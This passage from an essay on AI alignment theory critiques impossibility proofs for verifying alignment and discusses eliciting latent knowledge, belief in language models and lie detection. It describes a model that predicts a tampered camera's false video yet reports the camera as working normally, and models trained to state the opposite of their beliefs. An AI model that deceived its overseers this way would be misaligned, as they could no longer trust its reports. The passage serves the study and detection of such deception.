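The rest of the argument is about missing evidence. Agarwal imagines systems that take a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if it is above a certain threshold. A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 percent of inputs, so a threshold of 0.04 is acceptable and a threshold of 0.06 is not. These two systems differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a verifier that tests only other inputs cannot tell them apart. However, Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, so it could distinguish them by reading the threshold or running a single test at 0.05. The theorem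 therefore holds only for verifiers with access to nothing but outputs, and only for properties that no finite set of tests can settle.

Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. A fast method that computes guaranteed bounds on the output certified 49 percent of the intended safe region but failed at 64 percent. The failure shows a weakness in the method, because an exact check would have been easy. Each hidden unit switches on along a line, 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions, and the network follows a linear formula within each region.

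Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a useful guarantee must hold on every finite configuration, however large, and that checking this is co-RE-complete. On this view, exhaustively checking a system on real, finite hardware would not be enough, even though it is possible in principle. The proof uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. For any program *M*, we can write a logical sentence that describes a finite grid recording a complete run of *M*, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. Some finite grid fits this description if and only if *M* stops. An algorithm that could tell whether a sentence fails on every finite grid would therefore solve the halting problem.

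This proof is sound, but it treats the sentence as part of the input. It rules out a checker that works for every specification, but it doesn't show whether the specification a developer cares about is hard to check.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that checking a single finite environment is decidable, but argues that it is PSPACE-hard in the worst case for specifications written in a logic that can apply a rule repeatedly until the result stops changing. The paper assumes without proof that specifications for self-improving AI need this logic. It also claims that if P ≠ PSPACE, some specifications allow no procedure faster than exponential. That does not follow, because P ≠ PSPACE would rule out only polynomial-time procedures. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites a firmer basis for PSPACE-hardness, a 1985 result on checking whether a system obeys rules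 about its behaviour over time.

The second half of Gumbau Mezquita's paper is about self-modification. A fixed rule turns each program into its successor, and for some rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status will change. This follows from Rice's theorem. The paper then concludes that no algorithm can predict whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe, but its own example contradicts this. There, "safe" means finishing on every input, and the modification makes a program run forever on every input except 0. The successor is never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is always right. The undecidable question is whether the original program was safe, and the conclusion assumes that this is known. A further theorem, that a system can pass any finite set of tests at every stage of its evolution and still misbehave elsewhere, again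 covers only verifiers that look at outputs.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five "pillars of impossibility", and the proof of the computational one is sound. Yao turns a Boolean formula with *m* variables into a policy that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on all others. The policy is perfectly safe exactly when every input makes the formula true. Deciding whether this holds is coNP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems where every "no" answer has a quickly checkable proof, in this case an input that makes the formula false. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can decide it in every case. The argument still works if some error is tolerated, as long as the permitted rate is below 2<sup>−*m*</sup>, the rate that a single unsafe input would produce.

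Yao's proof does not apply to a tolerance of one error in a billion when a system has 30 or more variables, because 2<sup>−*m*</sup> is then less than one in a billion. This contradicts Yao's claim that the tolerance falls within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. The proof does apply with 29 or fewer variables, but there are then at most 537 million inputs, and a computer could try them all. For larger systems, three billion random tests without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. Yao's better argument is that a capable AI may seek out rare bad inputs instead of meeting them by chance. In that case even one bad input matters, and the coNP-completeness result applies in full.

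The geometric argument fails. Yao claims that robustly safe networks have measure zero among all parameter settings, so a random setting is almost certain to be unsafe. The proof shows that some small change to the parameters reduces a network's safety margin. But a network with more margin than it needs stays safe under any sufficiently small change, so the region of safe settings around it has positive measure. Yao also sampled 50,000 simple random policies, and 186 of them (0.372 percent) had a hazard probability below 1 percent. Yao presents this as support for the theorem, but if safe policies had measure zero, the expected number would be zero. The claim that training will almost never reach a safe policy depends on the same mistake.

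### A definition of safety comes first

All these proofs assume an exact definition of safety. Agarwal assumes a mathematically defined alignment score, Gumbau Mezquita a set of acceptable functions, and Yao a number measuring the harm of each output. The theorems are therefore not evidence that alignment is ill-posed. Yao argues in the same paper that a complete specification of "don't manipulate humans" cannot exist. If so, the coNP-completeness result does not directly apply to manipulation, because there is no exact definition of which outputs count as safe. Großmann avoids this difficulty by arguing first that alignment has no well-defined target, and then that even if somebody specifies one, nobody can guarantee in general that a system will meet it.

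A hardness result can apply to a vague property if it holds for every acceptable way of making the property precise. Rice's theorem often meets this condition. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it manipulates people, under any definition of "manipulation" that depends only on behaviour and that some programs meet and others do not. NP-hardness does not carry over as easily, because a property may be hard to check under one definition and easy under another.

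### Systems designed for checking

The theorems are also about arbitrary systems. The proof of Rice's theorem uses a program *N* that opens the vault only if another program stops, and the proof of NP-hardness uses a network built around a formula. Developers do not have to build either. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with a few components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, so nobody needs to check it afterwards. For example, if a programming language's only loop is "repeat *n* times", with *n* fixed in advance, every program in that language stops.

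In the published version of *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too. This is true only if the inputs are also limited. Consider a program that takes a number *n*, runs *M* for *n* steps, and opens the vault if *M* has stopped by then. The program halts on every input, but it keeps the vault shut on all of them only if *M* runs forever, so checking whether the vault always stays shut is as hard as the halting problem. If the inputs have a fixed length of *L* bits, a checker can try all 2<sup>*L*</sup> of them. As Melo and colleagues accept, the question is then decidable but still intractable.

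Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the model's outputs with a judge function, which replaces any output it rejects with a harmless default. Because the judge checks one output at a time, nobody has to verify the model on every possible input. The drawbacks are the extra computation needed to run the judge and the loss of useful work whenever the default appears. They take the judge function as given, and say that defining it would be the main difficulty in practice. In the SmartVault, defining a judge that could recognise every plan that loses the diamond would already solve the problem.

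Another option is to make the system prove that each action is safe before taking it. A simple program can check such proofs quickly, but Gumbau Mezquita points out that the system could not take safe actions whose proofs are too complicated. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) includes a certificate for how edits to a text affect its numerical representation. The certificate is always correct when it applies, but the condition it depends on held for 98 to 100 percent of long paragraphs and only 20 to 30 percent of short adversarial queries.

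Gumbau Mezquita objects to the reply by Melo and colleagues on the grounds that checking one finite machine does not cover whatever it later turns itself into. But the paper accepts that its theorem on self-modification may no longer apply if the system can make only a small, fixed set of changes, a restriction that would reduce its capacity for self-improvement.

In the builder-breaker game, too, a training method only has to work for the models it might plausibly produce, not for arbitrary ones. A breaker who cites Rice's theorem would still have to explain why every method within the budget might produce models as awkward as *N*. Melo and colleagues do not show that a system made from approved components could match an ordinary one with similar resources, so the competitive version of the problem remains open.

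## How to tell an undefined problem from a hard one

To tell whether a problem needs a definition or a faster algorithm, we can ask whether someone with unlimited computation could write a program to solve it. An overseer who has no program for verifying a neural network could then write one that tries every input the network can receive, at least for a property with an exact definition. A shopper who has no program for scoring fridges still could not write one, because they have not defined what the score should measure.

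### The test of unlimited computation

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explained how the institute used this test to choose research topics. He divided the open problems in AI into those that people could solve in principle but not in practice, and those that nobody could solve even by brute force. MIRI concentrated on the second kind.

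Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures with questions about them and scores the answers. A computer without limits could treat every program up to some length as a guess about how the box works. It would discard the programs that do not match the box's behavior so far, give more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and choose the answers they predict will score highest. This method would waste an enormous amount of computation, but it would learn to answer well. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the best plan might be to break it open and change the score.

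Suppose we want to write a program for a computer the size of Jupiter that controls robotic factories, and the program's only goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Soares argues that nobody knows how to write this program. Brute force would find programs that predict what the computer's sensors will show, but it would not reveal which parts of those programs represent carbon atoms. Even if somebody found those parts and labeled them "carbon", the label would have to keep referring to carbon when the computer replaced its model of atoms with one of protons, neutrons and electrons.

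MIRI's standard illustration of the test comes from the history of chess. In the 1830s, an automaton called the Mechanical Turk was touring the United States and beating most of its opponents. Poe argued that no pure machine could do this in an 1836 essay collected in *The Works of Edgar Allan Poe, Volume 4*. He reasoned that a calculating machine like Charles Babbage's works because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the last, and the opponent can make any legal move. He concluded that a mind must be directing the pieces. The Turk did have a human player hidden inside it, but Poe was wrong that a machine couldn't play chess that well.

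Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) describes how a machine could play perfectly. The machine follows every legal move and reply to the end of every possible game. Every game ends, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. The machine scores each final position +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won, then works backwards to score the earlier positions. A position with White to move gets the highest score among the positions White can move to, and a position with Black to move gets the lowest score among those Black can move to. A machine playing White then always moves to a position with the highest available score.

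Shannon estimated that chess has 10<sup>120</sup> lines of play, assuming about 30 legal moves per turn and 40 moves per player. A machine that examined a million lines per second would need about 3 × 10<sup>106</sup> years to choose its first move. The computer that first beat the world champion in a match, in 1997, searched only a tiny fraction of these lines.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues in *unbounded analysis* that people who could not solve a problem even with unlimited computing power are confused about what work needs doing. He imagines a programmer who accepts a philosopher's claim that a chess program should calculate the "ideal goodness" of each move. The programmer writes the code that displays the board, uses random numbers as placeholders for the goodness, and then discovers that nobody has explained what determines it. The programmer would have discovered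 this sooner by trying to write the program on a whiteboard.

### What the test misses

Chess was as well defined in 1836 as it was in 1950. Shannon chose it partly because the rules state exactly which moves are legal and what counts as checkmate. Poe would have failed the test because he did not know the method, so failing it may show only that nobody has thought of the right method yet.

It helps to ask for a program that checks a proposed solution instead of one that finds it. With unlimited computation, a checker is enough to find a solution because, as McCarthy observed, a machine can test every candidate. Poe could have described a check for an unbeatable chess strategy, which is to try it against every possible series of replies and see whether it ever loses.

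We also have to define "unlimited" computation. The halting problem is well defined but undecidable, so an ordinary computer would fail the test on it even with unlimited time and memory. Yudkowsky's version of the test sometimes allows hypercomputation, which includes imaginary machines that could run a program for infinitely many steps and then output whether it had stopped. We should allow these machines too, because the test is meant to detect missing definitions.

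Passing the test can also be misleading. Yudkowsky considers an AI building a successor with the same goals. With unlimited computation, the AI can simulate exactly what the successor would do. But this requires the AI to be larger than its successor. Assuming unlimited computation therefore removes the interesting difficulty, which was how an AI could trust a successor at least as powerful as itself. Yudkowsky's remedy is to restore that difficulty by adding a requirement, here that the AI must be able to approve a successor without predicting its every action, and then to try again.

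Finally, a failure may be due to missing evidence or conflicting demands, which no amount of computation can cure.

### Three further steps

We can separate these causes by adding three steps to the test. At each step, we keep everything we granted in the earlier ones, and we stop once we have an answer.

1. **Grant unlimited computation.** If someone can now write a program that settles the question, the problem is well defined and the obstacle is computational.
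2. **Grant every relevant fact.** If this makes the program possible, evidence was missing.
3. **Drop one demand at a time.** If the rest can then be met, the demands conflict.
4. **Try each sharpening of the key terms**, repeating the earlier steps for each. If the verdict changes from one sharpening to another, the problem is ill-posed.

The discovery of Neptune shows how missing computation differs from missing facts. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus strayed from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found it within a degree of that position. Astronomers had already had enough evidence but had lacked the calculation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which also uses Neptune as an example, points out that an AI can know more than its questioner either because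 it has more information or because it infers more from the same information. Unlimited computation would make up for the questioner's weaker inference but not for the missing information.

We have to state the relevant facts without using the disputed term, which here is "best". Granting the shopper "the fact about which fridge is best" would assume that there is one. We can instead grant the complete state of the shopper's brain, every choice the shopper would make in any circumstances, and how each fridge will perform. If those facts still don't determine the best fridge, the problem is undefined. Followers of Timothy Williamson would disagree, because they think a vague word has an exact boundary, and where it lies is one more missing fact. The practical advice would be much the same, since nobody knows how to collect evidence about where that boundary lies.

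Dropping a demand makes nearly every problem easier, so this step points to a conflict only if more computation and more facts have already failed to help. Dropping demands one at a time may not be enough. If a client's list contains two separate contradictions, we have to drop two demands together, one from each.

If every precise definition we try for the vague term gives the same verdict, the vagueness does not matter for this question. If the verdicts differ, the problem has rival standards, and its owner must choose between them. If nobody can produce even one precise definition, we cannot yet tell whether the standard exists but has not been stated, or the term refers to nothing.

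The table applies the procedure to four simple problems.

| Problem | Unlimited computation | Every relevant fact | One demand dropped | Each sharpening | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is a random chord to be longer than the triangle's side? | No help: the programmer must first choose how to draw chords | No help: nothing about the circle is hidden | No help: all three ways of drawing meet the stated demands | 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4 | Ill-posed |
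| Does this formula with 300 variables have a solution? | Solved by trying about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> combinations | Not needed | Not needed | Only one reading | Well defined, but perhaps intractable |
| Which side of a coin is facing up in a sealed box? | No help: nothing outside the box depends on the coin | Solved | Not needed | Only one reading | Underdetermined |
| Build a vault that opens for everyone who knocks and stays shut for thieves who knock | No help | No help, even with a list of all thieves | Solved by dropping either demand | The conflict remains whatever "thief" means, if thieves can knock | Conflicting demands |

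The diagnosis for the formula includes "perhaps" because the procedure can show that a problem is well defined, but not that it is hard. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson describes a formula that is true only if 1,001 pigeons can fit into 1,000 holes with no two sharing a hole. The usual search algorithms try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps, while a person sees at once that no arrangement works. To show that a whole class of problems is intractable, we need separate evidence, such as a proof of NP-hardness.

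How we diagnose the coin problem depends partly on how we describe it. Someone could treat "do not open the box" as a demand that conflicts with "always give the right answer". But under the procedure we grant facts before we drop demands, so the coin counts as a case of missing evidence. Either way, the remedy is to look in the box.

Real problems often have several obstacles. If the programmers of the diamond-making computer knew the true laws of physics, they could write a function that counts suitably bonded carbon atoms in any complete description of the universe. Part of their difficulty is therefore missing evidence. But the computer is also part of the world it has to predict, and its plans might damage its own hardware. Yudkowsky reports that nobody has a solution to this even with unlimited computation, so the programmers also lack a method, as Poe did. The definition of "diamond"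 is a smaller obstacle. It has borderline cases, such as the atoms on a crystal's surface, which have fewer than four carbon neighbours, but these are a tiny fraction of the atoms in a large crystal.

### Notions that depend on limited computation

The most serious objection to the procedure is that granting unlimited computation may change the question. Aaronson gives the example of a "known" prime number. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2<sup>43,112,609</sup> − 1, which has almost 13 million digits. Let *q* be the next prime after it. This defines exactly one number, and a program could find it, because there is always a prime between any number and its double. Yet nobody would have called *q* known. Aaronson suggests that the difference is speed. A fast algorithm can write out the digits of the record prime, but nobody knows one that provably finds *q* as efficiently. For someone with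 unlimited computation, both numbers would be equally known.

Most formal theories of knowledge assume that people know every logical consequence of what they know. Anyone who had learned the rules of chess would then know whether White can force a win. In another example, which Aaronson takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but could not name the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content.

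A system may also count as understanding partly because it works within limits. Shannon mentions a second way to play perfect chess, a "dictionary" that lists the right move for each of roughly 10<sup>43</sup> positions. Aaronson describes a similar table for conversation, with a reply for every possible exchange up to some enormous length. The table would be far too big for the observable universe, and many philosophers deny that it would understand anything. They are more willing to attribute understanding to a compact program that gives the same replies, because it could be so small only if it represented concepts and reasoned with them. Aaronson finds the idea that understanding depends on limits interesting but does not endorse it.

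Randomness and secrecy can also depend on an observer's computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses programs that stretch a short secret key into a long sequence of digits. Cryptographers believe that some of these sequences look random to any observer who lacks the key and is limited to polynomial time. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every key and find the one that reproduces the sequence.

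This has already caused a dispute about neural networks. Researchers often use a probe, a small program trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal state. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a language model's representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself, so searching for grammar there seems pointless. *Conditional probing* (2021) replies that this measure counts information regardless of how much computation is needed to extract it, even if that means decrypting a message without the key, and so misses the network's useful role in making the information easy to read.

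The procedure can meet the objection if it keeps any limit that is part of the question. Take the claim that no attacker program running for at most a billion steps can correctly guess, more than 51 percent of the time, which of two messages was encrypted. A judge with unlimited computation could settle this by trying every such attacker, still limited to a billion steps, since only finitely many of them behave differently within that limit. Worst-case alignment problems need the same care because they require a method to be competitive. To test whether the standard is defined, we give unlimited computation to the judge who decides whether a method has succeeded. If we give it to the method instead, we are testing whether its computational budget is the obstacle.

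Exact definitions of this kind exist for knowledge and information. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* describes a theory in which an agent has its own algorithm for answering questions and knows a statement exactly when that algorithm answers "Yes". *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* calls this explicit knowledge, to distinguish it from everything that follows from the agent's information, and lets the theorist require the algorithm to be fast. Finzi and colleagues define the amount of structure an observer with a stated time limit can learn from a dataset.

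Someone still has to choose the time limit, and Aaronson sees no sharp boundary between what people know and what they could work out. Trying different limits partly deals with this. If an agent answers correctly whether we allow a second or a day, it clearly knows the answer, and if the result depends on the limit, the case is borderline. A definition of knowledge also has to cover how the question is put and what the agent recognises in it. For example, most people cannot easily tell whether a six-digit number is composite (a product of smaller numbers), but they can tell at once that 432,150 is, provided they notice that it ends in 0. Aaronson says he has no idea whether a satisfying formal account of knowledge is possible.

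Researchers who study networks have to limit the methods they use to interpret a network as well as the network itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tested maps that translate a network's internal states into the steps of a proposed algorithm. When the maps were allowed to be complicated enough, almost every network matched the algorithm nearly perfectly, including networks that could not do the task. Requiring simple maps does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable the researchers were looking for. The procedure for telling an undefined problem from a hard one can handle notions such as knowledge, but researchers disagree about which precise definitions of them to allow.

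### Working before a definition exists

Another objection is that a definition often comes only with the solution, so people who insisted on having one first would never start. Christiano makes a related point in *My research methodology*. The inventors of zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define them. Computer scientists also often start with a loosely described hard case, such as a network of two dense clusters joined by only two links. They can leave it loose because they know how to fill in the details if it matters.

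Probability theory is an older example. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat discussed how two gamblers should divide the stakes if they stop playing early. In one of Pascal's cases, each player has staked 32 coins, the first to win three rounds takes all 64, and one player leads by two rounds to one. The leader would get 64 coins if he won the next round and 32 if he lost, since the players would then be level. The two outcomes are equally likely, so he should get the average, 48. Fermat reached the same division by a different method. Andrey Kolmogorov published the modern axioms of probability only in 1933, but any axioms that gave the leader a different share would have looked wrong. In the meantime, as Soares notes, people kept running into paradoxes when they reasoned about less clear cases.

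So work can continue without a definition, provided that there are clear cases to work on. A method that gets a clear case wrong is wrong on every admissible sharpening, so people can reject it before they choose one. Accepting a method is less safe, because it may get all the known clear cases right and still fail on others that nobody has considered. Yudkowsky also accepts that people sometimes have to reason about a quantity such as "move-goodness" before they can define it, but he says they should remember that the symbol stands for something they do not yet understand.

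## Is "what the model knows" well defined?

A method for eliciting latent knowledge succeeds if the model reports what it knows, so judging a method requires some standard for what a model knows. Christiano and colleagues leave that standard to human judgement, and they doubt that anyone will formally define knowledge before the problem is solved.

Every method that Christiano and colleagues had considered by 2021 failed in cases where nobody would hesitate to say that the model knew the answer. They would count it as significant progress to find a method that failed only in cases where it was debatable what the model "really knew".

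### Signs that a model knows something

A counterexample has to meet the three conditions of the builder-breaker game, and Christiano and colleagues explain what would satisfy each of them.

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that might clarify the words.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. The question should be about something concrete, and the situation should be a typical example of its kind. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off is a typical robber. Someone who replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years is not.
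- The model knows that the answer is wrong. This is most likely when the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

They also give a longer list of seven informal criteria for judging whether a model knew better. The table applies them to a case where a thief has tampered with the camera so that it keeps showing an undisturbed room. The model predicts that video but answers that the camera is working normally.

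| Criterion | In this case |
|---|---|
| The question is plainly about something in the outside world, here and in the training examples | Whether someone has tampered with the camera |
| The model's answer is very different from the right one | "Working normally" instead of "showing a false picture" |
| The thing in question has visible effects that people roughly understand | People know that a camera can show a false picture after someone tampers with it |
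| The model understands how people use the words, and answers correctly when people can tell what happened | It reports crude tampering that viewers can see for themselves |
| The thing in question matters to the model's training score | The best forecast of the video depends on whether the camera works |
| Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the thing in question, and the model scores better because of this | Certain internal values change when someone tampers with the camera, and the model uses them to forecast the video |
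| On this input, the same feature makes the model score much better than it would have if its answer had been true | A working camera would have shown the theft, so a forecast of an undisturbed room would have been badly wrong |

The last three criteria describe knowledge without using the word. Under these criteria, part of the model's computation tracks a fact about the world, and this improves the model's predictions.

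Christiano and colleagues do not claim that a model must meet all seven criteria to know something. Even if a model met them all, the builder could still argue that it did not really know. They also have no general way to test the criteria. The sixth, for example, depends on how complicated a function of the network's internal values can be and still count as a feature, which interpretability researchers also have to decide.

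### Narrow elicitation and its border cases

Christiano and colleagues also limit which questions the model has to answer. In "narrow" elicitation, a question counts only if it already means something to the person asking it and everyone who understood what had happened would agree on the answer. The model doesn't have to explain new concepts or describe events that people have no way of asking about.

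Most of the questions that matter are about why things look normal. If a camera shows healthy people, the ordinary explanation is that healthy people are standing in front of it. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, or at automata built to look like people. The model has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from all the others, but when the ordinary explanation is false, it doesn't have to identify the true one. It could even attribute the image to chance.

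Suppose an AI describes the world as fields that change at every instant, and someone asks it whether a chair is the one they were sitting on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the AI should say yes, because "it is the same chair" is the person's explanation of why it still looks the same. If somebody has swapped it for a carefully chosen copy, the AI should not give that explanation. If somebody replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute, people may disagree about whether it is still the same chair, and the sharpenings of "same chair" give different verdicts. But people will agree that "nothing has happened to it" is the wrong explanation of why it looks the same, since that is false on every sharpening.

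A question about history can also replace a vague question about what something is. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, it may be unclear whether the result is close enough to count as a strawberry. But an ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The assembled strawberry has no such history, so asking about history gives a clear answer. However, this test also rules out a perfect copy that the person might have been happy to eat.

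Neither approach works as well when the questioner's word comes from a false theory. Before doctors accepted that germs cause disease, many blamed it on miasma, a kind of bad air. Suppose an AI knows flu comes from a virus, but its overseers believe in miasma. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the overseers' only explanation for such a cluster is miasma. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real caused the cluster and "miasma" is the overseers' word for it. If someone had poisoned each guest instead, they would like the AI to say that there was no miasma. However, they would not accept a wrong answer about miasma as a counterexample, because the overseers' theory is too crude to support unambiguous statements. They regard what the AI should say here as a question for philosophy rather than machine learning.

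What the model is allowed to leave out depends on what its overseers understand. Suppose someone asks Bob for a random number and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain nudged him towards it. The model is allowed to attribute his answer to chance, since people expect no further explanation of a random choice. But suppose a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that remembers capital cities, and it makes him say that Paris is the capital of France. The model is not allowed to answer that Bob learned this at school. People have an explanation of how Bob knows capital cities, even if they can't describe the brain processes involved, and here that explanation is false.

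Narrow elicitation makes the questions much less vague, but it does not make "knows" any more precise. Even if it is clear what counts as swapping a chair, it may be unclear whether a particular network knows about the swap. Whether answers to clear questions would be enough to keep people safe is a separate issue.

### Whether language models have beliefs

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in connection with language models, which learn to predict text. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything, because it fundamentally just predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's training goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution favoured humans who passed on their genes, and humans came to track the truth in many areas as a by-product. A language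 model might likewise track which sentences are true because this helps it predict text, though they don't claim that any model does. Their earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), found that existing methods for reading a model's beliefs failed in basic ways, for example on sentences containing "not".

To settle the dispute, we would need a theory of when a physical system has a particular belief, which Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls a psychosemantics. Researchers could use such a theory for "thought logging", or recording what an AI system believes and wants as it runs. But Chalmers mentions that whether a system has a given belief might sometimes depend on whether a program halts. In that case the system's beliefs would be well defined, but no algorithm could identify all of them.

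According to one family of theories, interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. This is mostly how we attribute beliefs to other people, without looking inside their heads. We can also infer their beliefs from the bets they prefer. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely.

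Herrmann and Levinstein think this works badly for language models, which cannot collect a dollar and may not care about money. But researchers can read every number inside a model, change it and run the model again. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. They set four standards for such a tag.

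- **Accuracy.** What researchers decode from the tag should usually be correct on questions that the model ought to get right.
- **Coherence.** The decoded beliefs should fit together, so that the model does not, for example, mark both a sentence and its negation as true.
- **Uniformity.** The same tag should work across different subjects.
- **Use.** The tag should help to determine the output, so that changing the tag changes the output in a systematic way.

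Each standard excludes things that the others allow. For example, the SmartVault's predictor might represent a security guard's beliefs to predict what the guard will do. A well-informed guard is nearly always right, so this representation could be accurate, coherent and uniform. But the predictor would not use it to work out where the diamond is.

The standards suit beliefs about matters of fact. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) studied models' views on subjective questions, which have no correct answer to test accuracy against, so it relied on coherence and consistency. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applied the standards to representations of emotion inside language models. It found the strongest evidence for the use standard, only partial support for coherence, and nothing that corresponded to accuracy.

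A representation can meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards to varying degrees, and they don't say what degree is enough. They also want a belief-like representation to be useful to the people studying the model, so they would not count something that functioned as a belief inside the model if nobody could interpret or measure it. This matters for the worst-case problem, where the model may think in ways that people cannot follow. Such a model could meet Christiano and colleagues' criteria for knowing that someone had tampered with the camera, yet it might have nothing that Herrmann and Levinstein would count as a belief about the camera.

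More evidence would not resolve this disagreement. Researchers already have every number in the network, and with unlimited computation they could work out its response to every possible input. They would still disagree about which of these facts make something a belief.

However, a sceptic about belief does not have to give up on ELK. A model meets the criteria in the table if part of its computation tracks the tampering and this tracking improves its predictions. Someone who refuses to call this knowledge could still want to extract the information.

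### Experiments on belief

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested the interpretationist idea by trying to predict a model's answers from a single number. The study used 500 cases from each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify a secret enemy), and social science experiments with known results. The model was asked 16 questions about each case. Some asked how likely something was, such as that the patient had the disease. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient, and varied how serious a mistake would be or presented the choice as a bet.

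Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case had a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, representing the model's degree of belief. They estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. If *z* could affect the answers in any way, one number could encode any pattern of behaviour, and the test would be meaningless. They therefore required the probability of each choice to move steadily in one direction as *z* rose.

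For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Predictions for less capable models were much less accurate. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions, which suggests that one degree of belief per case was enough.

This is good evidence that the concept of belief helps predict what capable models say and choose. A human simulator could pass the same test, though. Its 16 answers would agree with one another, and *z* would be the human viewer's degree of belief. But the predictor's video forecasts would make sense only if something in the system had taken the tampering into account. An interpretationist would have to decide whether the predictor and the reporter are one believer or two.

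Smolin and Wilder raise the similar question of whether a belief belongs to the underlying model, to a persona it adopts or to a single run. They let models reason for a while, split the reasoning into separate continuations and measured the beliefs in each. The beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so "what the model believes" may have no single answer until someone specifies the run and the point within it.

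Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained probes to sort a model's internal states into true, false and neither. They applied the probes to 12 models, using statements about city locations, medical treatments and word meanings. To test coherence, they measured the probabilities for a statement *P*, another statement *x*, and the conditional "Given *x*, *P*". The three measurements were rarely exactly consistent, but the typical adjustment needed to make them so was only 0.015 to 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the subject.

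Dies and colleagues also measured how stable each belief was. The stability of a belief *P* is the share of statements *x*, among those the model doesn't reject, for which *P* still counts as believed given *x*. For a typical model, average stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medical treatments. They then repeatedly challenged the models in conversation about beliefs held with similar probability. The less stable of these beliefs shifted more in 83.3 percent of the combinations of model and subject.

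So the probes detected something that helps to predict behaviour. To meet the standard of use, researchers would also have to alter the internal state and see whether the answers changed. What counts as "believed" in this study also depends partly on the probe, because the cut-off is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the probe classifies as beliefs.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and checked the models' written reasoning to confirm those beliefs. Two detectors were probes, one used the probabilities of the model's outputs, and one was a judge that read the reasoning. When researchers prompted models to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, however, only the judge still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where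 guessing would score 0.5. Cooney attributes this partly to the study's selection of models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning.

Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe. This is more a problem of measurement than of definition. The probes did badly even when a model reasoned that one thing was true and then asserted the opposite, and few people would call the model's belief borderline in such a case.

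### A formal definition of an honest answer

Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues give a formal definition of honesty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which they use to prove limits on training by feedback. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model, made up of variables, arrows showing which variables affect which, and probabilities. One variable might be the weather and another a thermometer reading. Suppose that someone asks about a variable *Y* after the agent has observed *o*. The answer *y* is honest if, for every possible value *y*′,

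Pr<sub>A</sub>(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr<sub>A</sub>(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*)

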